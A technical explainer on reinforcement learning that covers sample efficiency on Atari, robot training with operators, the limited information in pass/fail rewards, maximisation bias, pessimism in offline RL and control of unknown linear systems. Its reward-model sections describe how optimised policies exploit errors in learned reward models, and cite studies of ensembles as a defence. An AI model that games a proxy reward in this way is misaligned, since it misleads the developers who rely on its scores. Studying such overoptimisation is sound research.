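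They also found a feedback loop in bootstrapping. Suppose an agent moves left and earns a point. Training raises the estimated value of moving left in that frame, and also in the next frame, because the two look almost the same. The bootstrapped target uses the highest value in the next frame, which is now the value of moving left, so the target rises again. If the agent keeps training on this one transition, the estimate approaches

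$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, even if the agent could never earn another point. A constraint that weakens the loop clearly helped on *Alien*, where rewards are frequent. It made less difference on the other three games, where the agent sometimes did slightly better without it.

Larger networks helped only when designers took steps against overfitting. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, BBF depends on weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and on periodically resetting some layers. When they made BBF's network five times as wide without adjusting these measures, its interquartile mean fell from 0.84 to 0.72, even though it used 14 times the computation. Five separate networks of the original size, with about as many weights in total, reached 0.96 and beat ordinary BBF on 15 of the 26 games, using about eight times its computation.

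### What uncertainty estimates contributed

Most of these gains did not come from measuring uncertainty. None of the components that Feigenbaum and colleagues list for BBF is an uncertainty estimate. Their own agent averages the value estimates of an ensemble of five networks but does not use the disagreement among them.

Averaging helps because an agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and noise can make that the wrong action. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and a network's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The network ranks the worse action first 36% of the time. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces this to 21%. Feigenbaum and colleagues gave each network its own replay buffer to keep the errors as independent as possible.

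Simulus does use disagreement. Four parts of its world model predict the next observation separately, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching places where they disagree. The bonus is

$$\delta=\mathcal{H}\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}P_i\Big)-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathcal{H}(P_i)$$

where P_i is the distribution that predictor i gives for the next token, and 𝓗 is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If all four predictors give a token a 50% chance, their average has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each prediction, so the bonus is zero. If two are certain that the token will appear and two are certain that it won't, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit but each prediction has none, so the bonus is 1 bit. The agent therefore looks for gaps in its knowledge and not for randomness.

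In separate tests, Cohen and colleagues removed the bonus, the prioritized replay, and the new way of predicting rewards and returns. Removing the bonus lowered performance the most. This is the best evidence in these studies that an explicit uncertainty estimate can improve performance even when the agent has only two hours of play and each exploratory step uses up some of it. But they ran the Atari part of these tests on only eight games, which they chose because performance on them varied a lot. The bonus also measures one-step uncertainty, so this result isn't evidence for the value uncertainty that an operator would want.

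Atari 100k probably understates the value of good exploration, because its designers chose games that don't require much of it. *Freeway* is an exception. The player scores only by crossing the whole road, and *DyMoDreamer* notes that a random policy will almost surely never score within the budget. The researchers therefore made the agent's early actions much less random on that game alone. Simulus scores 31.9 on *Freeway* and DreamerV3 scores 0, but Simulus's exploration bonus doesn't explain the difference, because the agent that Simulus builds on scored 32.3 without it.

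### On physical robots

Unlike a game simulator, a robot can't run faster than real time. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that 10 million training steps took about 19 days on a full physical system. At that rate, the 100,000 steps of the Atari test would take about four and a half hours.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) tested learning at this speed with a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. The robot learned six games, with four or five runs of each. The runs took five to six hours each, about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. Plastic gears had worn out in early versions, and the final robot has a fixed rule that briefly cuts a motor's power when its current gets too high. Javed and colleagues also found that even small differences between learning and deployment could make a learned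 policy perform significantly worse, so experience from one robot may be less useful on another, even one of the same design.

Some robots have learned much faster. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes without a simulator. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) says that robots with simple grippers can perform well after a few hours of reinforcement learning, but that a hand with 16 joints needs substantially more training with the same method.

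Many of the fast results on handling objects rely on an operator who demonstrates the task first and takes over when the robot goes wrong, so the robot doesn't have to find its first success by chance. The results also depend on how much the starting positions vary. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods in a simulator, on the same task with a narrow and a broad range of starting positions.

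| Method | Success, narrow range | Success, broad range |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD (demonstrations) | 84% | 0% |
| HiL-SERL (demonstrations and interventions) | 94% | 2% |

A claim that a robot learned a task in an hour therefore means little without the range of situations it learned to handle.

Ankile and colleagues looked at where a partly trained policy failed. It succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. If an operator supervises 50 episodes from random positions, about 37 of them will start outside that quarter and will probably include no failures. Most of the operator's time, which is the scarce resource here, is therefore spent watching the robot do what it can already do.

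Their method starts with 100 demonstrations, each typically lasting 10 to 19 seconds. In each later round, the robot first works alone for 50 episodes to show where it fails. The operator then supervises 50 or 100 more episodes. Some start from the positions where the robot has just failed, and the rest start as far as possible from every position tried so far. If the robot makes a serious mistake, such as dropping an object, the operator corrects it and then demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position. The correction alone would teach the robot how to pick up a dropped object but not how to avoid dropping it.

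On three real tasks, this way of choosing episodes, together with a value function that also learned from failures, raised the final success rate by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method of learning from corrections. The researchers scored 2,550 evaluation episodes without knowing which policy was running. The method uses observed failures and distance from past data, rather than a network's uncertainty estimate, to find what the robot has not yet learned. This is practical when a person can place the robot's objects anywhere.

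Other gains are harder to judge. *DexHiL* (2026) used human corrections to improve a pretrained policy for a robot hand. After three rounds the policy pulled a tissue from a box in 95% of trials, compared with 80% for a simpler way of using corrections. But each method had only 20 trials, so the difference is three trials.

Relying on human help also limits how long training can run. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that operators get tired, react late and cost money. Their system still needs one demonstration but no human intervention afterwards, which removes most of the human work.

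### One bit per attempt

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is pretrained on trillions of tokens of text. It predicts each token and is then given the actual one. In reinforcement learning, it typically writes a long solution to a problem, and a program checks the answer and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass-or-fail result carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the most it can learn from the result is the entropy

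$$\mathcal{H}(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail outcome provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time. It provides less at lower success rates, because the model mostly fails and another failure adds almost no new information.

A common training method makes the problem worse. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the tokens in its better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. The last column below gives the chance that 16 attempts include at least one pass and one fail.

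| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Average attempts per success | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1,000 | 1.6% |

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, compares how much a model can learn per token in RL and in pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Text is partly predictable, so the group estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In RL, a pass or fail result gives at most 1 bit for a whole solution. For a solution of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. The group considers a million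 tokens a reasonable guess for software tasks that take a person an hour or two, and at that length the ratio is 3 million.

These figures are upper limits on how much information a model could learn per token of computation, and Oxford AIGI notes that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. They don't measure sample efficiency, because a model can need a lot of computation for each attempt and still need few attempts.

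Reinforcement learning often improves a pretrained model quickly. A model can go from rarely solving a type of problem to usually solving it within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes the improvement is visible after ten. Each step includes many attempts, but the rewards still provide little information in total. For example, 1,000 steps with 500 attempts each, graded pass or fail, provide at most 500,000 bits, or about 60 kilobytes.

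One speculative explanation is that the few bits concern exactly what the developer wants the model to learn. A pass or fail grade on an equation depends only on whether the model solved it, whereas most of the information in a page of text is about which words its author chose, and little of it helps a model solve equations. Pretraining has already supplied the language, the facts and a range of possible approaches, so reinforcement learning only has to make the good approaches more common. In principle, 20 bits are enough to pick one approach out of a million.

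The same arithmetic explains why agents that start from nothing need so much more experience. Finding the combination of the 20-step lock takes 20 bits, but an agent that presses buttons at random and learns only whether the lock opened gets about 0.00002 bits per episode. The agent that also noticed where the lock jammed learned far faster. The limit of one bit per attempt applies only to learning from the reward, and an agent can also learn from everything else it observes. World models learn from every frame of a game. A language model that runs code also receives error messages, which it can use during the attempt, but the usual training method doesn't teach it to predict them.

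### What pretraining changes

The explanation above implies that pretraining helps most when the model already succeeds some of the time. An attempt at a task with a 0.1% success rate gives about a seventh as much information as an attempt at one with a 1% success rate. At the 0.1% rate, the model writes about 10 million tokens per success if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and about a billion if each attempt is a million tokens long.

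Before reinforcement learning begins, developers can raise the model's success rate by training it on text that resembles the behaviour they want, much as they would give a robot demonstrations. They can also choose tasks that the model solves about half the time and replace them with harder ones as it improves.

Another option is to reward partial success. A programming task with ten independent tests, each of which the model passes half the time, could give up to 10 bits instead of 1. Real tests are rarely independent, because one bug can make several fail. Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a more detailed score.

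*AtariBench* (2026) compared general models pretrained on images and text with agents that had each trained on a single game. The specialized agents came first on 14 of 16 games, which shows that pretraining is a poor substitute for practice at fast control. The comparison doesn't measure sample efficiency, because it doesn't match the amounts of training.

Practice may also have narrower effects than pretraining. Oxford AIGI notes that training early Atari agents on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. The group hypothesizes that language models will similarly improve deeply on the tasks developers train them on, and less on others. If this is right, a high score on a trained task is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than it was when pretraining produced most of the improvement.

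Attempts also provide little information when a policy is nearly reliable. The entropy formula is symmetric, so an attempt at a task with a 99.9% success rate carries as little information as one with a 0.1% rate. At 99.9%, the model fails about once in a thousand attempts, so each failure takes many attempts to find. The robot operators had the same problem when they watched a policy succeed in the easy region. They could place objects where the robot had failed before, but the developer of a language model may not know which tasks will make it fail.

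## Why does optimisation exploit estimation errors, and does pessimism prevent it?

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors largely cancel when averaged over all ten actions, but the agent uses only the highest estimate, which averages 1.54. With 1,000 actions, the highest estimate would average 3.24.

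Researchers call this excess "maximisation bias". It arises because the agent's choice depends on the estimator's errors. An estimator can do well on a fixed test set, which is chosen independently of those errors, and still overestimate the actions an agent picks for their high estimates.

The errors don't have to be random or independent for the highest estimate to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if all m actions in a state are worth the same, and the errors in their estimates average zero across the actions but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at a few sample points, using different points for each of ten actions. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible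 curves fitted the sample points better but overestimated more between them.

### Overestimates in learned values

Bootstrapping passes the excess to earlier states. Suppose the agent moves through a chain of states, each with ten actions whose true value is zero, the errors are independent across states, and γ is 0.9. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 in the last state, 2.9 in the state before it and 4.2 in the one before that. In a long chain the excess approaches 15.4.

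If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right actions. In practice the overestimation varies between states and actions, so it changes their ranking. These overestimates also give no sign that a value is uncertain, unlike the optimism an exploring agent adds deliberately.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two value functions on different parts of the agent's experience. One picks the next action and the other evaluates it, so the bootstrapped target becomes

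$$r+\gamma\,Q'\Big(s',\,\arg\max_{a}Q(s',a)\Big)$$

In the earlier example, two actions are worth 10 and 9, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The higher of the two estimates averages 10.7. If a second, independent set of estimates is used to evaluate the chosen action, the result averages 9.64. The agent also receives 9.64 on average, because it picks the worse action 36% of the time. Double Q-learning therefore corrects the overestimate but does not improve the choice in that state.

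Double DQN, the deep learning version, saves computation by using an older copy of the same network as the second value function. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared it with DQN on six Atari games. DQN's value estimates ended up consistently above the actual returns of its policies, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimation, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns.

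However, an older copy of a network shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists in Double DQN for this reason. When they trained two value functions instead, overestimation fell further and the new agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing data, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, so it can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying that action.

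*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a single choice between several actions to illustrate the problem. If each reward has a variance of 1, the average of N recorded rewards has an error with variance 1/N, so rarely tried actions tend to have the largest errors. Suppose one action is worth 1 and was recorded 100 times, while 99 others are worth 0 and were recorded once each. The highest of the 99 single rewards will be about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward will usually choose a worthless one.

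A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimate. If the penalty is 4/√N, the good action's estimate falls from about 1 to 0.6, while that of the best-looking worthless action falls from about 2.5 to −1.5, so the agent now chooses the good action.

For tasks with several steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and compute

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\big(\widehat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}\big)(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

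The first term on the right is the estimated reward at step h plus the estimated value of the next state. Γ is the penalty. (They also restrict the result to the range of possible returns.) The penalty has to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, it covers the error in the first term for every state, action and step at once. When it does, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

$$V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

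where V* is the value of the best policy, π*, and the average runs over the states and actions that π* would visit. The records can be arbitrarily thin elsewhere without affecting the bound, because the penalty stops the agent from choosing an action only because its estimate is too high. In the example with 100 actions, the bound is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the penalty covers every error with more than 99% probability.

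The guarantee is weak if the records contain few examples of the actions the best policy would take. Suppose one of the rarely tried actions was really worth 3. Its estimate after the penalty would be about −1, so the agent would usually choose the action worth 1 and lose 2 points. The bound allows a loss of up to 2 × 4 = 8 when the best action was tried only once. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. When transitions and rewards are linear in known features, their method's guarantee matches the best possible one up to factors of the number of features and the horizon.

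In those linear processes, if the records cover the best policy's path well enough, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. The bound also grows with H², where H is the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires 16 times as many episodes to guarantee the same loss.

The theorem assumes that the data come from the same process that the policy will face, so it doesn't cover a robot whose brakes have worn out since its operators collected the data. It also assumes that the penalty is valid. Jin and colleagues derive a valid penalty for the linear case, but the penalties that deep learning agents compute from ensembles have not been proved valid.

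### Keeping to a baseline policy

Another approach is to limit how far the new policy can depart from an existing one. This suits an operator who already has an acceptable policy and wants safe policy improvement, meaning a new policy that is very unlikely to be much worse than the old one. A simple rule is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever}\quad N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

where π_b is the baseline policy that produced the records and N(s, a) is how often they contain that state and action. The rest of the probability goes to the well-tested action with the highest estimate.

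For example, suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the records contain too few examples of the third. The new policy still takes the third action with probability 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the better of the other two. A penalty would probably have ruled out the third action. The baseline rule keeps its probability unchanged, because a high or low estimate based on a few examples is a poor reason for changing a policy that works. However, the new policy also keeps the baseline's mistakes wherever data are scarce.

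### Learned models of the environment

A planner that searches a learned model for the best route has the same problem. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good routes, and the model's errors in their returns are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the chosen route will look about 16 points better than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can cut through the corner of a wall, the search is likely to find that shortcut, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere else.

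Designers can apply pessimism inside the model by replacing the predicted reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u is the uncertainty about the next step, such as the disagreement in an ensemble of models, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Jin and colleagues say that two pessimistic model-based methods from 2020 succeeded in experiments.

As with per-step exploration bonuses, the sum of these penalties overstates the uncertainty of a long route if the errors at different steps are independent. The sum can be about right if the errors all push the return in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates skidding. A designer seldom knows in advance which case applies.

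### Reward models

When developers train a language model to write replies that people prefer, they can't ask a person to grade every attempt. Instead, they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies and use it to score each attempt. The language model then learns to write replies with high scores. If the reward model overrates some kinds of reply, training makes those replies more common.

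*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured how far optimisation exploits errors in a learned reward model. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

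They optimized by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

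$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n has its highest gold score, 1, at n ≈ 150. At n ≈ 22,000 the score is down to 0.75, although the proxy score is still going up. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

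Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more. Penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in true reward. If a proxy score is the true reward plus such an error, and the two have equal variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but the expected true reward still rises with the score. A fall requires a different kind of error, for instance one that grows as replies become less like the training examples.

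The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023 two groups tested whether ensembles of reward models could prevent over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) combined the scores of five models in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose four models give a reply 1 point and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, so the outlier has doubled the score. The minimum is 1. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 0.

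Their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. There was no over-optimization with the minimum or the penalized mean, but there was with the plain mean when labels were noisy.

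In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the two pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty on divergence. To eliminate it with a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied how much ensemble members had in common. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task and size.

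The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the middle size, they predicted people's choices between summaries with a mean accuracy of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more, and also overrated each other's choices. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave once a policy is optimized against it.

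Ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from one run, and both worked better than single models. Policies still exploited errors that every member shared. If all five members give a bad reply the same high score, no rule for combining the scores can detect the error. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

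This also affects how an operator should check a trained policy. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then used the first to train the policy and the second to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The second model gave a fairer estimate, like the second value function in double Q-learning. But both models shared pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

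The members of ensembles that use less compute have even more in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output heads and got gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. That comparison also used a gold model in place of people, so it can't show whether the heads share errors about human preferences. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another comparison in which separate small sets of added weights were more effective against reward hacking than separate output heads.

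### How much optimization the data can support

More preference data raises the limit slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that, with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

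$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only 38%. The formula also suggests how much divergence to allow: about the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and only 57% for M. These results barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, but the evidence for √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies.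 They have not tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

Their proof shows that optimisation does no harm if the reward model's score is the exact average of the true reward under a correct posterior. The expected true reward of the chosen reply then equals its expected score, however hard the policy optimises. In the opening example, an agent that knew all ten actions were equally good would ignore the noisy estimates and expect 0. So maximisation bias comes from treating raw estimates as if they were correct posterior averages. To use this remedy, developers would need a correct prior over human preferences, which they don't have.

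### Penalizing randomness instead of ignorance

Pessimism about epistemic uncertainty steers an agent away from unfamiliar states, which is unhelpful if the agent is still supposed to explore. For this reason, Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, proposed penalizing aleatoric uncertainty instead. A single network predicts both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the bootstrapped target, and the agent trains towards

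$$r+\gamma\big(\mu(s',a')-\beta\,\sigma(s',a')\big)$$

plus a term that rewards varied actions. Here σ covers the randomness of one step, not of the whole return. Özalp argues that random transitions and the constantly changing policy make the targets vary, and that this variation causes overestimation. He counts all of it as aleatoric, although the part that comes from the changing policy and errors in the network isn't randomness in the environment.

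Özalp compared the method with a version that took the lower of two networks' estimates, a common form of epistemic pessimism. The new method scored higher on eight of nine simulated control tasks. When two established algorithms were included in the comparison, it came first on four of the nine. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because he chose its penalty and another training setting separately for each task based on the results.

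The experiments show that an agent can control overestimation without an ensemble while it is still collecting data, but not that the method would work on a fixed dataset. An action that appears once in the dataset can have a large error and a small predicted σ, so it may receive almost no penalty.

The penalty also remains when there is nothing left to learn. The robot at the road crossing has a known 50% chance of earning 100, so σ is 50 and a β of 0.25 lowers the estimate from 50 to 37.5. Özalp found that agents with larger penalties took longer routes around a danger zone. An operator may want this risk aversion, but it does not correct an error in the estimate.

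### When the penalty is too large

Özalp's tests also show how much the right amount of pessimism varies. The table gives average scores for four of the tasks, with all other settings the same.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 | 5,842 | 5,539 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,489 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 7,603 |
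| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | −78 |

The largest penalty tripled the score on Hopper, but it halved the score on HalfCheetah and made the LunarLander agent fail.

Planning for the worst case can be even more cautious. A robust agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of possible transition functions. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why this is often too cautious. Designers find it hard to construct the set and may make it too large. And to keep the computation manageable, they usually let the worst case differ from state to state, even when those worst cases can't occur together. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether a floor slopes left or right plans as if the floor slopes whichever way does more harm at each step.

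A designer with a simulator can try several penalties and keep the best, as Özalp did. With only a fixed dataset, the designer can't safely run each candidate policy to see how it performs. Choosing the penalty with the highest estimated value doesn't solve this, because a smaller penalty always raises the estimates, and the choice would again favour errors.

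## When is an unknown system too hard to learn to control?

A pessimistic agent looks for a policy that does acceptably well under every model consistent with its data. Sometimes no such policy exists, because two plausible models require opposite actions. For example, if you don't know which way a boat's rudder is connected, steering gently left is no more cautious than steering gently right.

Control theorists can say precisely when this kind of ignorance is costly if the system is linear:

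$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, measured as deviations from the operator's target. The input u is the agent's action, such as a motor force, and w is random noise. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes how the input affects it.

The simplest useful policy is a linear gain, u = Kx, which sets the input in proportion to the deviation. The next state is then (A + BK)x plus noise. A gain stabilises the system if it makes deviations die out, which requires every eigenvalue of A + BK to have magnitude below 1. When the state is a single number, this means a + bk lies between −1 and 1.

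### Two systems that need opposite inputs

Suppose the state is a single number, a is at least 1, and b is either +1 or −1. To stabilise both systems, a gain k would have to keep both a + k and a − k between −1 and 1. Their sum is 2a, which is at least 2, so they can't both be below 1 and no such gain exists. With a = 1.1, the gain −1.1 cancels the deviation in one step if b is +1. If b is −1, it multiplies the deviation by 2.2 at every step, or about 2,700-fold in ten steps.

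An agent with memory can avoid this problem. It tries −1.1 for one step, and if the deviation roughly doubles, it switches to +1.1. This works because the input's effect is easy to see.

Now suppose that b is either +0.01 or −0.01, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the agent tests the system with inputs of size u = 1. Each input shifts the next state by 0.01, a tenth of the noise. An agent that knows a can subtract ax from each new state and average the remainders. The standard error of the average equals the shift after

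$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{bu}\Big)^2=100$$

samples. At that point the agent still gets the sign wrong 16% of the time, and reducing this to 1% takes about 540 samples. Meanwhile, an uncontrolled deviation grows by 10% per step. After 100 steps it has grown almost 14,000-fold, so a deviation of 1 millimetre has become 14 metres.

The state's growth makes *a* easier to learn, because a large state stands out from the noise. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, a survey by Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), reports that under certain conditions the error in estimating an exploding system shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. But a growing state gives no extra information about the sign of *b* if the inputs stay small.

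A larger input would almost certainly reveal the sign in one step. With u = 100, the input shifts the state by 1, which is ten times the noise. Small, cautious inputs are dangerous in this example because they leave the sign uncertain. But the agent can use the large input only if its motor is strong enough and its surroundings can tolerate a push in the wrong direction. A safety filter, which overrides dangerous inputs, also can't choose a correction until its designer knows which way the inputs push.

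*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two states. The input moves only the second state, which moves the first through a coupling coefficient α. To stabilise the system, the agent has to know the sign of α. As α approaches zero, the number of samples needed grows without limit, so any guarantee that a finite number of samples is enough has to assume a minimum coupling strength.

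### Acting as if the estimate were true

The usual test problem is the linear quadratic regulator. The agent tries to minimise the long-run average of a per-step penalty that is quadratic in the state and the input, such as x² + u². If A and B are known, the best policy is a linear gain that a computer can calculate efficiently. If they aren't, the most direct approach is certainty equivalence, which means estimating A and B from data and then using the gain that would be best if the estimates were exact.

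For example, suppose that the next state is ax + u plus noise with variance 1, and the cost is x². The best gain is −a, which leaves only the noise, so the average cost is 1. If the agent's estimate of a is wrong by e, its gain leaves a fraction e of each deviation uncorrected, and the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{1-e^2}$$

An error of 0.1 raises the cost by about 1%, and an error of 0.01 raises it by 0.01%. An error of 0.9 multiplies it by more than five. If the error reaches 1, the gain no longer stabilises the system and the cost is infinite.

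Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the general case follows the same pattern. If the errors in A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most ε² times a constant that depends on the system. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

This result favours a method that treats its estimates as exact over one that allows for their errors. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller, which stabilises every system consistent with the estimates and their error bounds. The bound on its extra cost is proportional to ε, not ε², although according to the survey this may be a weakness of the proof. But its guarantee of stability holds for much larger errors. A designer with a rough model therefore has good reason to use robust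 control, while one with an accurate model can treat the estimate as exact.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives an explicit threshold for how small the errors must be, 1/(54P⁵). Here P measures how much deviations add to the expected total cost under the best policy. When the state is a single number, starting at x adds Px². With a = 1.1, b = 1 and a cost of x² + u², P is about 1.8 and the threshold is about 1/950. With b = 0.01, P is about 2,100 and the threshold is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is far too small for any practical measurement to reach. If the errors are above the threshold, a gain may still stabilise the system, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

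### Inputs that steer and inform

When an agent learns while controlling the system, its regret here is the total extra cost it incurs over T steps compared with the best gain. If the extra cost at step t shrank in proportion to 1/t, regret would grow only as the logarithm of T, to about 14 after a million steps. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can achieve this in general. The best possible regret grows as √T, which is 1,000 after a million steps.

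Learning to control an unknown system is hard because a good policy produces uninformative data. Consider two systems, both with a cost of x² + u². One has a strong motor, with a = 1.1 and b = 1, and its best gain is about −0.70. The other has a weak motor, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, and its best gain is about −0.44. A gain of −0.70 makes a + bk equal to 0.40 in both systems, so they produce statistically identical data. If an agent has the weak motor but its estimates describe the strong one, it will never see evidence against those estimates, and its cost will stay about 7% higher than necessary.

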